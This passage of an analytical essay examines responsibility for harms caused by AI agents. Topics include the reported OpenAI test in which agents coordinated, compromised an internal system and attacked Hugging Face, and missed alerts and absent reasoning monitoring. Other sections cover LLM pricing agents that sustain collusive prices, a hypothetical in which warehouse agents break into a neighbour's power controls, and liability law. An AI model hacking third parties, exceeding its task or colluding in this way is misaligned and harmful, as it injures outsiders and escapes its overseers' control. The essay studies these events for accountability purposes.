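| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the test and to the contact between agents; on-call staff advise that there is no need to stop it |
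| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have compromised an internal system, and start repairs |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI does not notice |
| 17 July | Having read that Hugging Face suffered an intrusion, OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests, connect its agents to the attack and tell Hugging Face |

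OpenAI called the attack a rare and unexpected combination of events. It involved previously unknown software flaws, and nobody could have predicted exactly which company the agents would attack or how. But Thompson's standard requires only that people should have known that mistakes of this kind were likely, and agents had already contacted one another, reached the internet and compromised an internal system. Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, wrote in *Fortune* that AI developers had long expected such an incident and did not know how to prevent it. If so, they had even more reason to watch closely for one.

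OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. This goal did not require going without monitoring, which can alert staff without limiting what a model does. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many of its agents, but not in these tests. It estimates that the monitoring it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had by then improved its monitors using what it learned from the attack, but simpler monitoring might also have helped.

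It is less clear what individual employees could have foreseen. The responders on 27 June knew that the agents were in contact, but OpenAI reports that the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not grasp this, or its significance, in early July. The on-call staff may have seen only a test behaving oddly, and those who approved the restart may not have known about the earlier warnings. Each of them might have a partial excuse. OpenAI as a firm has a weaker one, because it had the information and could have brought it together in a meeting. It also controlled whether the tests resumed. If firms can be blamed at all, there is a good case for blaming OpenAI for taking a risk that it had reason to recognise, though not for intending the attack.

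Some people who worked there may still be to blame. Someone may have read the June alert carelessly, or known enough to insist on a longer pause but not done so. As with the Herald of Free Enterprise, the pattern of missed warnings may be worse than any one person's mistake.

### What the companies said

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had carried out the attack. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reported that the company said two of its models were "responsible". That word could simply mean that the models caused the attack, but "blamed" in the headline suggests that they were also at fault. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that a spokesperson had called the incident "unprecedented" and promised a review with outside advisers. It also reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions about the incident.

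In August, OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and that AI agents could now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". Both can be true, because a firm can be to blame for a risk without ordering the harm. In its public statement, OpenAI wrote that some early warning signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but in its technical report, published the same day, it wrote that they "could have". Only the first wording comes close to admitting fault. In both documents, OpenAI added that it was judging with the benefit of hindsight.

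Security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, for its article *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that the July announcement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He wanted OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study, and to provide computing resources worth $100 million to help build cyber defences. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would call the first request a demand for accountability. The second looks more like a request for repair. OpenAI could grant both without anyone deciding who deserves blame.

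### "Civilizations" and the search for a leader

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the episode in a blog post, *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*. According to Rao, Patel compared the agent that first asked for help to Philip of Macedon, and PHASEONE to Philip's son Alexander. The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) objects that neither OpenAI nor the outside researchers had written of "civilizations", and that Patel speculated about the frustration the agents "felt". Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) suggests the comparison was compelling because people could understand it.

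Robert Hart argued in The Verge's *The rise of AI ‘civilizations’ and the fall of corporate responsibility* that such words can shift responsibility for the attack from a company to the AI it built. Dooms similarly thinks that describing the agents as if they were people shields OpenAI's technical blunders from scrutiny and even earns the company admiration. The security engineer Heidy Khlaaf, whose criticism Rao summarises, thinks that words like "rogue" hide how much badly specified objectives and poor security contributed to the attack.

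These critics are right that claims about the agents' feelings are speculation. But the agents did coordinate, and that was out of the ordinary even though the security failures were not. Calling the agents organised does not excuse OpenAI, just as calling a gang organised does not excuse someone who knowingly armed it. Readers might still take it as an excuse, but none of these critics presents a measurement of whether they do. Saying simply that OpenAI hacked Hugging Face would mislead in a different way, since nobody at OpenAI seems to have decided to do so. "OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an OpenAI test" is duller, but it mentions both the agents and the company.

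Grinbaum explains the appeal of such stories with an ancient Jewish text, the Book of the Watchers. In it, two hundred angels plan to go down to Earth and take human wives. Their leader, Shemihazah, fears that the others will back out and leave him to be punished alone, so they all swear an oath on Mount Hermon. Grinbaum calls it a "Hermon moment" when people retell a group's gradual formation as a single founding act. The agents swore no oath, and the message that comes closest to a founding act was a request for help, sent about five hours after other agents had started exchanging messages elsewhere.

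PHASEONE was not the main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face, although Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* calls it "the new boss". It was easy to notice because it sent hundreds of assignments, but it seems to have lost interest when the attack turned up nothing it could use. Grinbaum warns that if the collective becomes the villain of the story, the people who designed, deployed and supervised the agents may receive less scrutiny. People who want a founding scene may also want a leader to blame, but blaming PHASEONE could have the same effect, and PHASEONE had no say in whether the tests resumed on 7 July.

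## Harms from separate systems that form no group agent

Pricing programs can do harm together without sending one another any messages, unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which sent tens of thousands. If competing shops each use a program to set prices, customers may end up paying nearly as much as if one company owned every shop, even though the shops never agreed on anything. Economists call this tacit collusion, though some avoid the term because "collusion" has a specific meaning in competition law.

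### How two programs can keep prices high

Suppose two shops on the same street sell the same drain cleaner, which costs them $3 a bottle. Each morning, a program at each shop sets the price at $5 or $6, using both shops' prices from the day before as input. Each program's only instruction is to maximize its own shop's profit over time. A hundred customers come each day. They split evenly if the prices are the same, but 90 go to the cheaper shop if the prices differ.

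| Prices | First shop's profit | Second shop's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $6 | $150 | $150 |
| First charges $5, second charges $6 | $180 | $30 |
| Both charge $5 | $100 | $100 |

On any single day, a shop earns more by charging $5, whatever the other does. But suppose both programs have come to charge $6 after a day when their prices matched and $5 after a day when they differed. If one program cuts its price to $5, its shop earns $180 that day and $100 the next, when both charge $5, before both return to $6. The shop earns $280 over the two days, compared with $300 if its price had stayed at $6. A program that learns by trial and error can learn to stop making such cuts. Customers then pay an extra dollar a bottle, possibly without either owner knowing why.

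The result depends on how much the programs value later profit. If a dollar tomorrow is worth *d* dollars today, a price cut pays only if 180 + 100*d* is more than 150 + 150*d*, which means *d* is below 0.6. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues more generally that when agents differ in patience, the less patient one has more reason to cut its price, so high prices are harder to sustain.

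Low prices can also last between patient programs, because if both always charge $5, neither gains by switching to $6. The arithmetic shows that high prices can last, but not that programs will reach them.

### From simulations to petrol stations

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated sellers that used Q-learning, an older method of learning by trial and error. For each situation *s* and price *p*, a program keeps an estimate Q(*s*, *p*) of the profit that will follow, now and later. After each round it corrects the estimate:

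new Q(*s*, *p*) = old Q(*s*, *p*) + *a* × [profit this round + *d* × best Q in the next situation − old Q(*s*, *p*)],

where *a* sets how fast it learns. The simulated sellers consistently learned to charge more than competitive prices without communicating. They punished a price cut for a limited time and then gradually returned to high prices, much as the two shops do. In VoxEU's *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing and collusion*, the researchers warned that such programs "leave no trace of concerted action".

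It was unclear how much this mattered outside simulations. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) note that these programs need long, costly training and that competitors can easily exploit them. Other economists argued that some of the high prices arose only because the programs had not tried enough alternatives.

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, could not observe which stations had bought it, so they looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to oil prices and the weather. They classified a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes occurred within four weeks. Stations that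 adopt software may differ from the rest in other ways, so the researchers used adoption across each station's brand to isolate the software's effect.

Clark and Ershov (2023), in a shorter article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that adoption raised margins by about 15%. The increase occurred only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins did not rise if only some stations adopted, but they were almost 40% higher where all adopted than where none did.

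In the markets where every station had adopted pricing software, stations became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut by immediately cutting their own prices, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This fits the two-shop example but is only indirect evidence. Clark and Ershov knew of no direct evidence that any station or supplier had acted anticompetitively, and nobody could see whether neighbouring stations used the same program. Harrington (2024) reports that many German stations adopted one supplier's software.

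### Language models as sellers

Language models can set prices without special training. Fish and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 compete for 300 rounds, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. The product cost $1, competition would have led to a price of about $1.47, and a single owner of both sellers would have charged $1.92. One version of the instructions stressed profit, and the other added that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices, with profits close to a monopolist's.

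The models often generated text about avoiding a price war. To test whether this text affected prices, the researchers replaced some of the models' plans with sentences advising against a price war. Prices rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that stressed profit. The average price was $1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

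The researchers also told GPT-4 sellers that earlier profit is better than later profit. The two-shop calculation implies that enough impatience should lower prices, but the average price barely changed, from $1.689 to $1.685. The sellers wrote about price wars more often than before, perhaps because the instruction drew attention to the future.

Real competitors may use different models. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in each market and gave them the cheapest models from four companies. The price would have been $1.33 under competition and $2.05 under a monopoly. The last column shows the average share of a monopoly's extra profit that the sellers captured over 20 runs.

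| The four sellers | Average price | Share of the extra profit |
|---|---|---|
| All Claude | $1.91 | 79% |
| All Gemini | $2.29 | 72% |
| All DeepSeek | $1.51 | 24% |
| All GPT | $2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | $2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | $1.41 | 2% |

The GPT sellers earned little because their prices drifted too high and drove customers away. Those customers were worse off than under a monopoly, so low profits don't prove that a market is competitive. Twenty runs are too few to be sure about most effects of mixing models, though the evidence is stronger for the drop in the market with one of each model.

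In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini held prices up and DeepSeek followed at about six cents less, which won it more customers and more profit. Lee points out that a search for the seller that led prices upward would therefore identify a different seller than a search for the one that gained most.

How a seller uses its model also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied two sellers of identical goods, a market in which competition usually pushes prices close to cost. Models that set a price every round from a full record of past prices could keep prices high. Models that worked from summaries, and only occasionally updated the odds of charging each price, moved towards competitive prices when they faced copies of themselves. An inspector who checked only the seller's model and its instructions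 could therefore miss what keeps prices high.

### Can strangers be to blame together?

The philosopher Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even a random collection of people can be morally responsible for failing to act together. In her best-known case, strangers in a subway car watch a bully beat a defenceless person, whom they could save by acting together. If it is obvious what they should do, we can blame them collectively for not doing it. If it isn't, we may still be able to blame them for not organising themselves into a group that could decide. *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections* defends a similar view, on which the strangers need not be organised but must have practical knowledge of what they should do together.

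That condition already makes the passengers a poor comparison for the shop owners. The passengers can see the beating, but the owners may not know that their programs are keeping prices up, let alone what they should do about it together.

Stephanie Collins would not blame the passengers as a group. She asks separately who caused a harm, who has a duty to act and who is to blame. Her main example is the Great Pacific Garbage Patch, a vast area of floating plastic waste. It would still exist if Coca-Cola had designed its bottles differently or one trawler had kept its nets, but not if people and firms in general did not use so much plastic. Collins therefore thinks that plastic users as a whole caused it. List uses the same reasoning to trace the Herald's missing lights to the company rather than to one manager.

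But plastic users as a whole can't decide anything, so on her view they can't have a duty or be to blame.

| | Can it cause a harm? | Can it have a duty? | Can it be to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate actors, such as all plastic users | Yes | No | No |
| A coalition, such as the plastics lobby | Yes | No | Probably not |
| An organised group, such as Coca-Cola | Yes | Yes, if it is able to act and there is a reason why it should | Yes, if it can respond to moral reasons and its own decision led to the harm |

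Coalitions are the hardest case because their members share a goal and respond to one another. Collins imagines two organisations that both want to clean up the patch. One starts in the west, so the other starts in the east. Their joint "decision" is only the sum of their separate decisions. By contrast, if half of Coca-Cola's board wants to call the patch "regrettable" and the other half "deplorable", and they settle on "awful", the company has decided something that none of its directors would have chosen alone. Collins would blame each member of the plastics lobby for joining a group that does harm, but not the lobby itself as a further wrongdoer.

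The pricing programs respond to one another but pursue rival goals, so they seem closer to the plastic users than to the lobby. Some of the models in Lee's study wrote about "cooperating", though Lee treats such text as a description rather than proof of what caused their behaviour. Sellers who charge a monopoly price are arguably acting as one agent, and Jørgensen and colleagues' test might count them as one in some markets, but they would still have no way to consider together whether their prices are fair.

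### Who has a duty to organise?

A group that doesn't exist yet can't have a duty to create itself, so on Collins's view any duty to organise falls on each person separately. Each passenger should call out to the others and be ready to join in. A passenger who does this and gets no answer has done their part, which seems right. But if each passenger waited for a signal and had a good excuse for waiting, nobody is to blame, even though together they could have stopped the beating. Held's view avoids this gap only by blaming the passengers as a group, which could not have made a decision.

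For competing sellers, organising may make things worse. Shop owners who meet to discuss prices could easily form a cartel, which competition law forbids. They also have less need to organise than the passengers, because one seller can sometimes break the pattern alone. If one of the two shops always charged $5, the other would do best to charge $5 too. The German results also suggest that one station without the software was enough to keep margins from rising in small markets.

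However, a shop does not normally have a duty to charge less than it could. Sellers more plausibly have a duty not to use a program that they know punishes competitors for cutting prices. Many sellers could plead ignorance. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, and the reply was that it wouldn't. They conclude that merchants could all act in good faith and still end up with high prices. A large chain has less of an excuse, since it can see its margins jump after it installs the software and can afford to find out why.

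### The supplier and the regulator

A software supplier is an organised group, so it can have duties of its own, and it may know more than any of its customers. If it sells to neighbouring petrol stations, it can run copies of its program against each other before sale to see whether prices rise. Clark and Ershov also warn that a supplier that collects data from competitors can become the hub through which they coordinate. In 2022 and 2023, plaintiffs in the United States brought more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage, a maker of rent-setting software, claiming that landlords had used the software to coordinate on higher prices.

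The supplier is a less obvious candidate for responsibility when each seller uses a different one. Four sellers choosing among four models can form 35 mixes, of which Lee tested 11. If sellers can use each model in two ways, there are 330 mixes. Each supplier could test its own program carefully and still not know what would happen in a particular town.

A competition regulator can look at the whole market. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators find out which petrol stations use which software and test suspicious programs in simulated markets. An inspector could enter a price cut for one of the two shops and watch whether the other shop's program retaliates. Bichler and colleagues' results suggest that such tests should copy how sellers actually use their programs.

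Collins describes three ways in which an organised group's duty can fail: the group may be unable to act, there may be no reason to assign it the duty, or it may have the duty and neglect it. The regulator has a reason to hold the duty because protecting competition is its job, but it may be unable to act. Clark and Ershov wrote in 2023 that in most jurisdictions, a firm that adopted pricing software on its own would not break competition law, because authorities look for communication between competitors. A regulator might therefore find a harmful pattern and have no power to end it, in which case the duty passes to the legislators who could grant that power.

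Asking sellers to instruct their models not to collude is unlikely to be enough. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which this instruction did not reduce collusion between language models, but an outside enforcement mechanism did. Köbis and colleagues had more success with an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls. Perhaps models can more easily recognise a false report than a price that is harmful only because of how a competitor will respond.

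This does not make regulators blameworthy for high prices they had no reason to expect. But high prices can last for years, unlike List's stampede, which is over before anyone can respond. A regulator that has read the petrol study, has the power to investigate and does nothing is neglecting its duty.

### Creating a group that can answer for the harm

Another approach is to create an organised group before anything goes wrong. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose this for large networks of AI agents in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They worry that such networks could together reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do any task that people routinely do, even if no single agent could. They note that company law can hold a firm liable as a single legal entity instead of its individual employees, and call for similar legal and technical structures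 for groups of AI agents.

They do not describe such an entity in detail, but they suggest several rules for the markets in which the agents would trade:

- Every agent has a permanent identity linked to a legal owner.
- Before taking on risky work, an agent deposits money, which it loses if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently.
- Monitors look for signs of collusion, such as several supposedly independent agents fixing prices.
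- Insurance pays for some harms when responsibility is unclear.

If the two shops' programs traded in a market with these rules, an investigator could identify their owners at once, and overcharged customers might get money back. But the deposit would not cover tacit collusion very well, because a program that has learned that price cuts are unprofitable may be neither malicious nor negligent. The market's designers would need a rule about the pricing pattern itself, such as a limit on retaliation against price cuts.

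Company law is also a less helpful comparison for competitors than for a team. A firm has directors who can change what it does, and its owners have usually chosen to invest in it. The two shops have no common directors, and each might fairly object to paying for what the other's program did. If the law treated them as one entity, people could sue it, but it would still have no one who could decide to lower the price.

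The organisation that runs the market is a better candidate, because it could set the rules, watch all the programs at once and suspend those that keep prices high. It could therefore have the duty that the separate sellers can't have together. It would also need independent supervision, since Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful interests, or the AI agents themselves, might capture the bodies that enforce the rules. The organisation could only govern sellers that trade through it, and two petrol stations on the same road don't need to.

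## How law assigns liability when no one intended the harm

A court can order someone to pay for a harm that nobody intended. Several legal rules allow this, but most developed around human employees and ordinary goods, and some work badly for AI agents.

Suppose the drain-cleaner firm rents a model from a developer and builds a team of AI agents on it to keep its warehouse cool. The warehouse shares a limited electricity supply with the building next door, where a translator called Rosa lives above a bakery. One hot night there isn't enough power for both buildings. One agent finds a way into the neighbours' power controls, another approves a plan to cut off their electricity, and a third carries it out. Rosa falls on the dark stairs and breaks her wrist, the power cut corrupts files on her computer, and the bakery's stock thaws. Nobody at the firm or the developer told the agents to cut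 the neighbours' power.

| What the neighbours lost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Rosa's treatment, and earnings she lost because of her wrist | €9,000 |
| The cost of recovering Rosa's family photographs | €500 |
| A translation that Rosa had nearly finished | €1,000 |
| The bakery's stock | €4,500 |
| Total | €15,000 |

### Answering for employees

Under *vicarious liability*, an employer pays for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If a night watchman had cut off the power, Rosa would have to prove that he wronged her, that the firm employed him, and that his act was closely enough connected with his job.

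A person harmed by an AI agent can't hold the firm liable for the agent's wrong, because in law an AI agent is not a person and so can't commit one. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Otherwise, he points out, a company that replaced its writers or doctors with AI would save on liability as well as wages.

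Air Canada tried to use the responsibility gap to avoid honouring a discount its chatbot had promised a passenger. It argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", but a Canadian tribunal held that the airline was as responsible for its chatbot's words as for the rest of its website. That reasoning suits statements a company makes to its customers. It is less clear that it helps Rosa, who was never a customer of the firm and didn't rely on anything it told her.

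### A guilty person at the top

Most serious crimes require a guilty mind. Under the traditional English rule, a company has one only if somebody who counts as its "directing mind", such as a director, is guilty. In 1971 the House of Lords applied this rule to the supermarket chain Tesco, after a shop charged a customer more for washing powder than its poster advertised. The branch manager had failed to check the shelves, but he was too junior to be Tesco's directing mind, so the company escaped conviction. The prosecution over the Herald of Free Enterprise ferry disaster failed because of the same rule.

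The rule favours large companies, whose directors know least about daily work. Britain has relaxed it for some crimes. Under a 2007 act, a company can be guilty of manslaughter because of how its senior managers organised its activities, even if no individual manager is proved guilty.

The drain-cleaner firm's directors knew nothing about the break-in, so the firm is not guilty under the traditional rule. Promoting the AI agents wouldn't change that, because even an agent that ran the whole company would have no guilty mind in law. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) discusses a chatbot that told Jaswant Singh Chail that his plan to kill the Queen was "very wise". A person who had said this would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The judge thought the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, but did not decide whether the chatbot was culpable.

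Under criminal law, courts can already convict people who use someone innocent, such as a small child, to commit a crime, and they could presumably treat a person who orders an AI agent to steal in the same way. But the firm gave its agents a lawful task, and they went beyond it. Krook would make users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and developers liable for some harms to the public. This would fill the gap, but courts would then convict some people who had done nothing blameworthy.

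### Adding up what employees know

US federal law makes it easier to convict a company, because a crime that an ordinary employee commits at work can count as the company's own. In 1987 an appeals court went further in *United States v. Bank of New England*. US banks must report cash transactions over $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer named James McDonough handed a teller several checks totaling more than $10,000 and left with the cash, and the bank reported none of these withdrawals.

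The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew whatever its employees together knew from their work. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second knew another and a third knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The bank objected that this would let a jury convict it merely for poor internal communication. The appeals court upheld the instruction, reasoning that large companies divide up knowledge and shouldn't be able to plead innocence because no single employee knew everything.

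Pooling established only the bank's knowledge. The jury also had to find that an employee had wilfully failed to file a report, or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. The judge told jurors to consider how the bank had taught its staff the rules, checked compliance and responded to warnings. The prosecution may not have needed pooling at all, since a former teller testified that a head teller knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable.

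Suppose an engineer at the warehouse knew that the agents could reach outside networks, an electrician knew that the power supply would run short in hot weather, and a manager knew that the agents had bypassed limits before. Even if together they knew enough to expect trouble, a prosecutor would still have to show something like flagrant indifference, such as the firm ignoring an alert.

The AI agents had more information than any of these people, since they had exchanged messages about the neighbours' controls. The 1987 ruling attributes to a firm the combined knowledge of its employees, but it isn't clear whether an agent's messages count as part of that knowledge. The court's reason for combining employees' knowledge suggests that they should, because a firm could otherwise reduce the knowledge the law attributes to it by replacing its staff with software.

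### Failing to prevent a crime

Some offences don't require a guilty mind in the company. Under Britain's Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if a person who performs services for it pays a bribe to win business for it, unless the company shows that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Since September 2025, large organisations in Britain have faced a similar offence of failing to prevent fraud. The prosecutor has to prove the bribery or fraud, and a convicted company pays a fine.

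An offence of this kind seems well suited to AI agents, because liability depends on the company's precautions and not on what its senior managers knew. But the existing offences require a crime by a person, and neither covers breaking into computers. Parliament could create a new offence for companies that fail to prevent an AI agent from doing what would be a crime if a person did it. That charge would also describe the drain-cleaner firm's conduct more accurately than a hacking charge. Any fine would go to the state, though, so Rosa would still need another way to get her money.

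### Negligence

Rosa's most natural claim is that the firm was negligent. She would have to prove that it owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this caused her injury. She could make the same claim against the developer, but would have to prove the developer's carelessness separately.

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a rough test of reasonable care, under which a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Suppose an accident like this one has a 30% chance of happening in any year, and blocking the agents' outside connections would cut that to 10%. If the accident would cause €15,000 of harm, the block prevents €3,000 of expected harm a year. If the block costs €500, the firm is careless to leave it out.

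In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk from AI agents. It clearly isn't adequate for the people they injure. Once the firm installs the block, no one is at fault for the remaining 10%, so Rosa gets no compensation if the accident still happens.

Carelessness may also be hard to trace. In Farrar (2026), *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes an agent that divides a task among thousands of other agents, so that no human can easily reconstruct who decided what. Deng and colleagues' method found the decisive step in only about half of the failures in one test set, so a court would want better evidence.

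### Strict product liability

Under strict liability, a manufacturer must pay for the damage its defective product causes, however careful the manufacturer was. The victim must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product, so Rosa can try to claim under strict liability.

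Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning, and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. Now that researchers have shown that AI agents can behave worse in teams than alone, the firm could hardly defend its team of agents by proving that each one was safe by itself.

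A company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so the drain-cleaner firm is probably the manufacturer of its agents. The model is a component of those agents, so its developer is liable too if a defect in the model made them defective. Rosa could then claim full compensation from either company and leave the two to divide the cost. The developer can avoid liability if it proves that the defect was due to the firm's design or instructions. Neither company can use a contract term to limit what it owes Rosa.

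The directive also makes proof easier. If a company fails to provide relevant evidence it is required to disclose, the court presumes the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, Rosa only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The company may then try to rebut the presumption.

However, the directive covers only part of the €15,000. Rosa can recover €9,500 for her wrist and her photographs. She gets nothing for the translation, because it was professional data, and the bakery gets nothing if it is a company, because the directive protects only people. The directive also excludes money lost without any damage of the kinds it covers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) illustrates this with JPMorgan Chase, which announced in October that customers who give an AI agent their login details will have to bear the losses themselves.

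These limits affect a firm's incentives. Suppose the firm saves €1,000 a year by using the agents instead of a night watchman, even after paying for the block, but the agents still cause €1,500 of expected harm a year.

| Rule | What the firm can expect to pay each year | Cheaper choice for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if the firm takes reasonable care | €0 | Keep the agents |
| Strict liability for all the harm | €1,500 | Hire the watchman |
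| The directive, if courts find the agents defective | €950 | Keep the agents |

Only full strict liability gives the firm a financial reason to stop using agents that do more harm than good. The directive comes close, but it leaves too much of the loss with the neighbours.

A manufacturer also avoids liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to reveal the defect while it controlled the product, unless national law removes this defence. The firm's own ignorance is not enough, because the test is what anyone could have discovered. Still, the defence covers much the same cases as the responsibility gap that remained after the criticism of Matthias, in which a machine does harm that nobody could have foreseen. In those cases Rosa may have no one to blame and may also receive no compensation.

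### Europe in December 2026

The directive applies to products that first reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The European Union corrected the text in May, but many summaries give the date as 9 December. Member states must also put the directive into national law, and some are late. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that the Austrian government had not yet sent its bill to parliament.

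In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims prove that someone's fault led an AI system to harm them. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in October 2026 in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted the rules to cover testing and development as well. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, answered that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, was enough, but fines under that Act don't compensate victims.

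Van Sparrentak's request addresses a gap in the new directive, which doesn't make manufacturers liable for products they never put on the market or into service. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. The directive also compensates only natural persons, and Hugging Face is a company. Hugging Face would therefore probably have recovered nothing under the directive, even if it had been in force in July.

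A German court took a more direct approach in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. According to Schneier, the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers, and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. On this view, liability does not depend on finding a careless employee or a guilty director. Schneier calculates that Google could be producing 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and five trillion searches a year. The true number must be lower because not every search produces a summary, but the ruling could still be very expensive for Google if it stands.

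The European Commission may soon test the AI Act on AI agents that escape. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission plans formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model Claude attacked three organisations during tests. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the decision could slip to January and that the Commission says it has so far only asked for information. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. The act exempts research, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether it covers models that break out of a test. One possible answer is that the companies failed to assess the risks of their own research, a human failure that occurred before any agent escaped.

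### The United States after the summer's attacks

The Trump administration wants the threat of lawsuits, rather than new safety rules, to keep AI companies careful. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc 2026) explains why this may not work. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, and it is unclear whether a model's developer or the business using it should be liable when an agent acts on its own. Law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human and "no one could be liable under current law". *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini 2026) finds that the gaps in liability are especially serious for developers.

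Since January 2026, companies that develop, modify or use AI can't defend themselves in California by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes how a legal nonprofit, LASST, used this rule in September to sue OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. LASST claims that OpenAI broke a state law against knowingly accessing computers, or causing access to them, without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". LASST has also asked the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

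Even if OpenAI loses a defence, LASST still has to show that the company acted knowingly. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running out of control. Even if that is true, it doesn't establish that OpenAI knew the agents were breaking into another company's servers. A court that pooled what OpenAI's employees knew might still find that nobody there knew about the break-in while it was happening. In November the state of California also sued OpenAI over the attack. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the company's reply that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI".

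Members of Congress have proposed several ways to make developers liable. Stanciuc's article on the administration's policy describes the first two in the table, and *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in Transformer in December 2026, describes the third.

| Proposal | When the developer would be liable | Could Rosa claim from the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Bill by Senators Hawley and Murphy | It failed to put reasonable limits on its model's hacking skills | Only if such limits were missing |
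| Draft by Representative Trahan | Its model did harm, even if it took reasonable care | Probably |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Its model took unintended actions against third parties | Probably |

The SAFE AI Act draft, which has one Republican backer so far, most directly answers Weil's worry because it makes the lack of intent irrelevant. But it could be hard on developers. The drain-cleaner firm decided to connect its agents to a network that reached the neighbours' controls, and the developer may have had no way of knowing. The EU's approach seems better here because Rosa can collect from either company, and the two can then argue about who was at fault.

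### Should an AI agent be a legal person?

A lawsuit needs a defendant, and courts may be unable to find an owner for some AI agents. Leibo and colleagues suggest making such agents legal persons. They see personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that lawmakers can assign separately, so an agent could be sued and penalized without having the right to vote. Nobody would have to decide whether the agent is conscious.

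One proposed model for AI agents is maritime law. When a ship does damage and its owners are abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship itself. If nobody pays the claim, the court can sell the ship to compensate the victims. A court might similarly seize an AI agent's money or stop its software from running.

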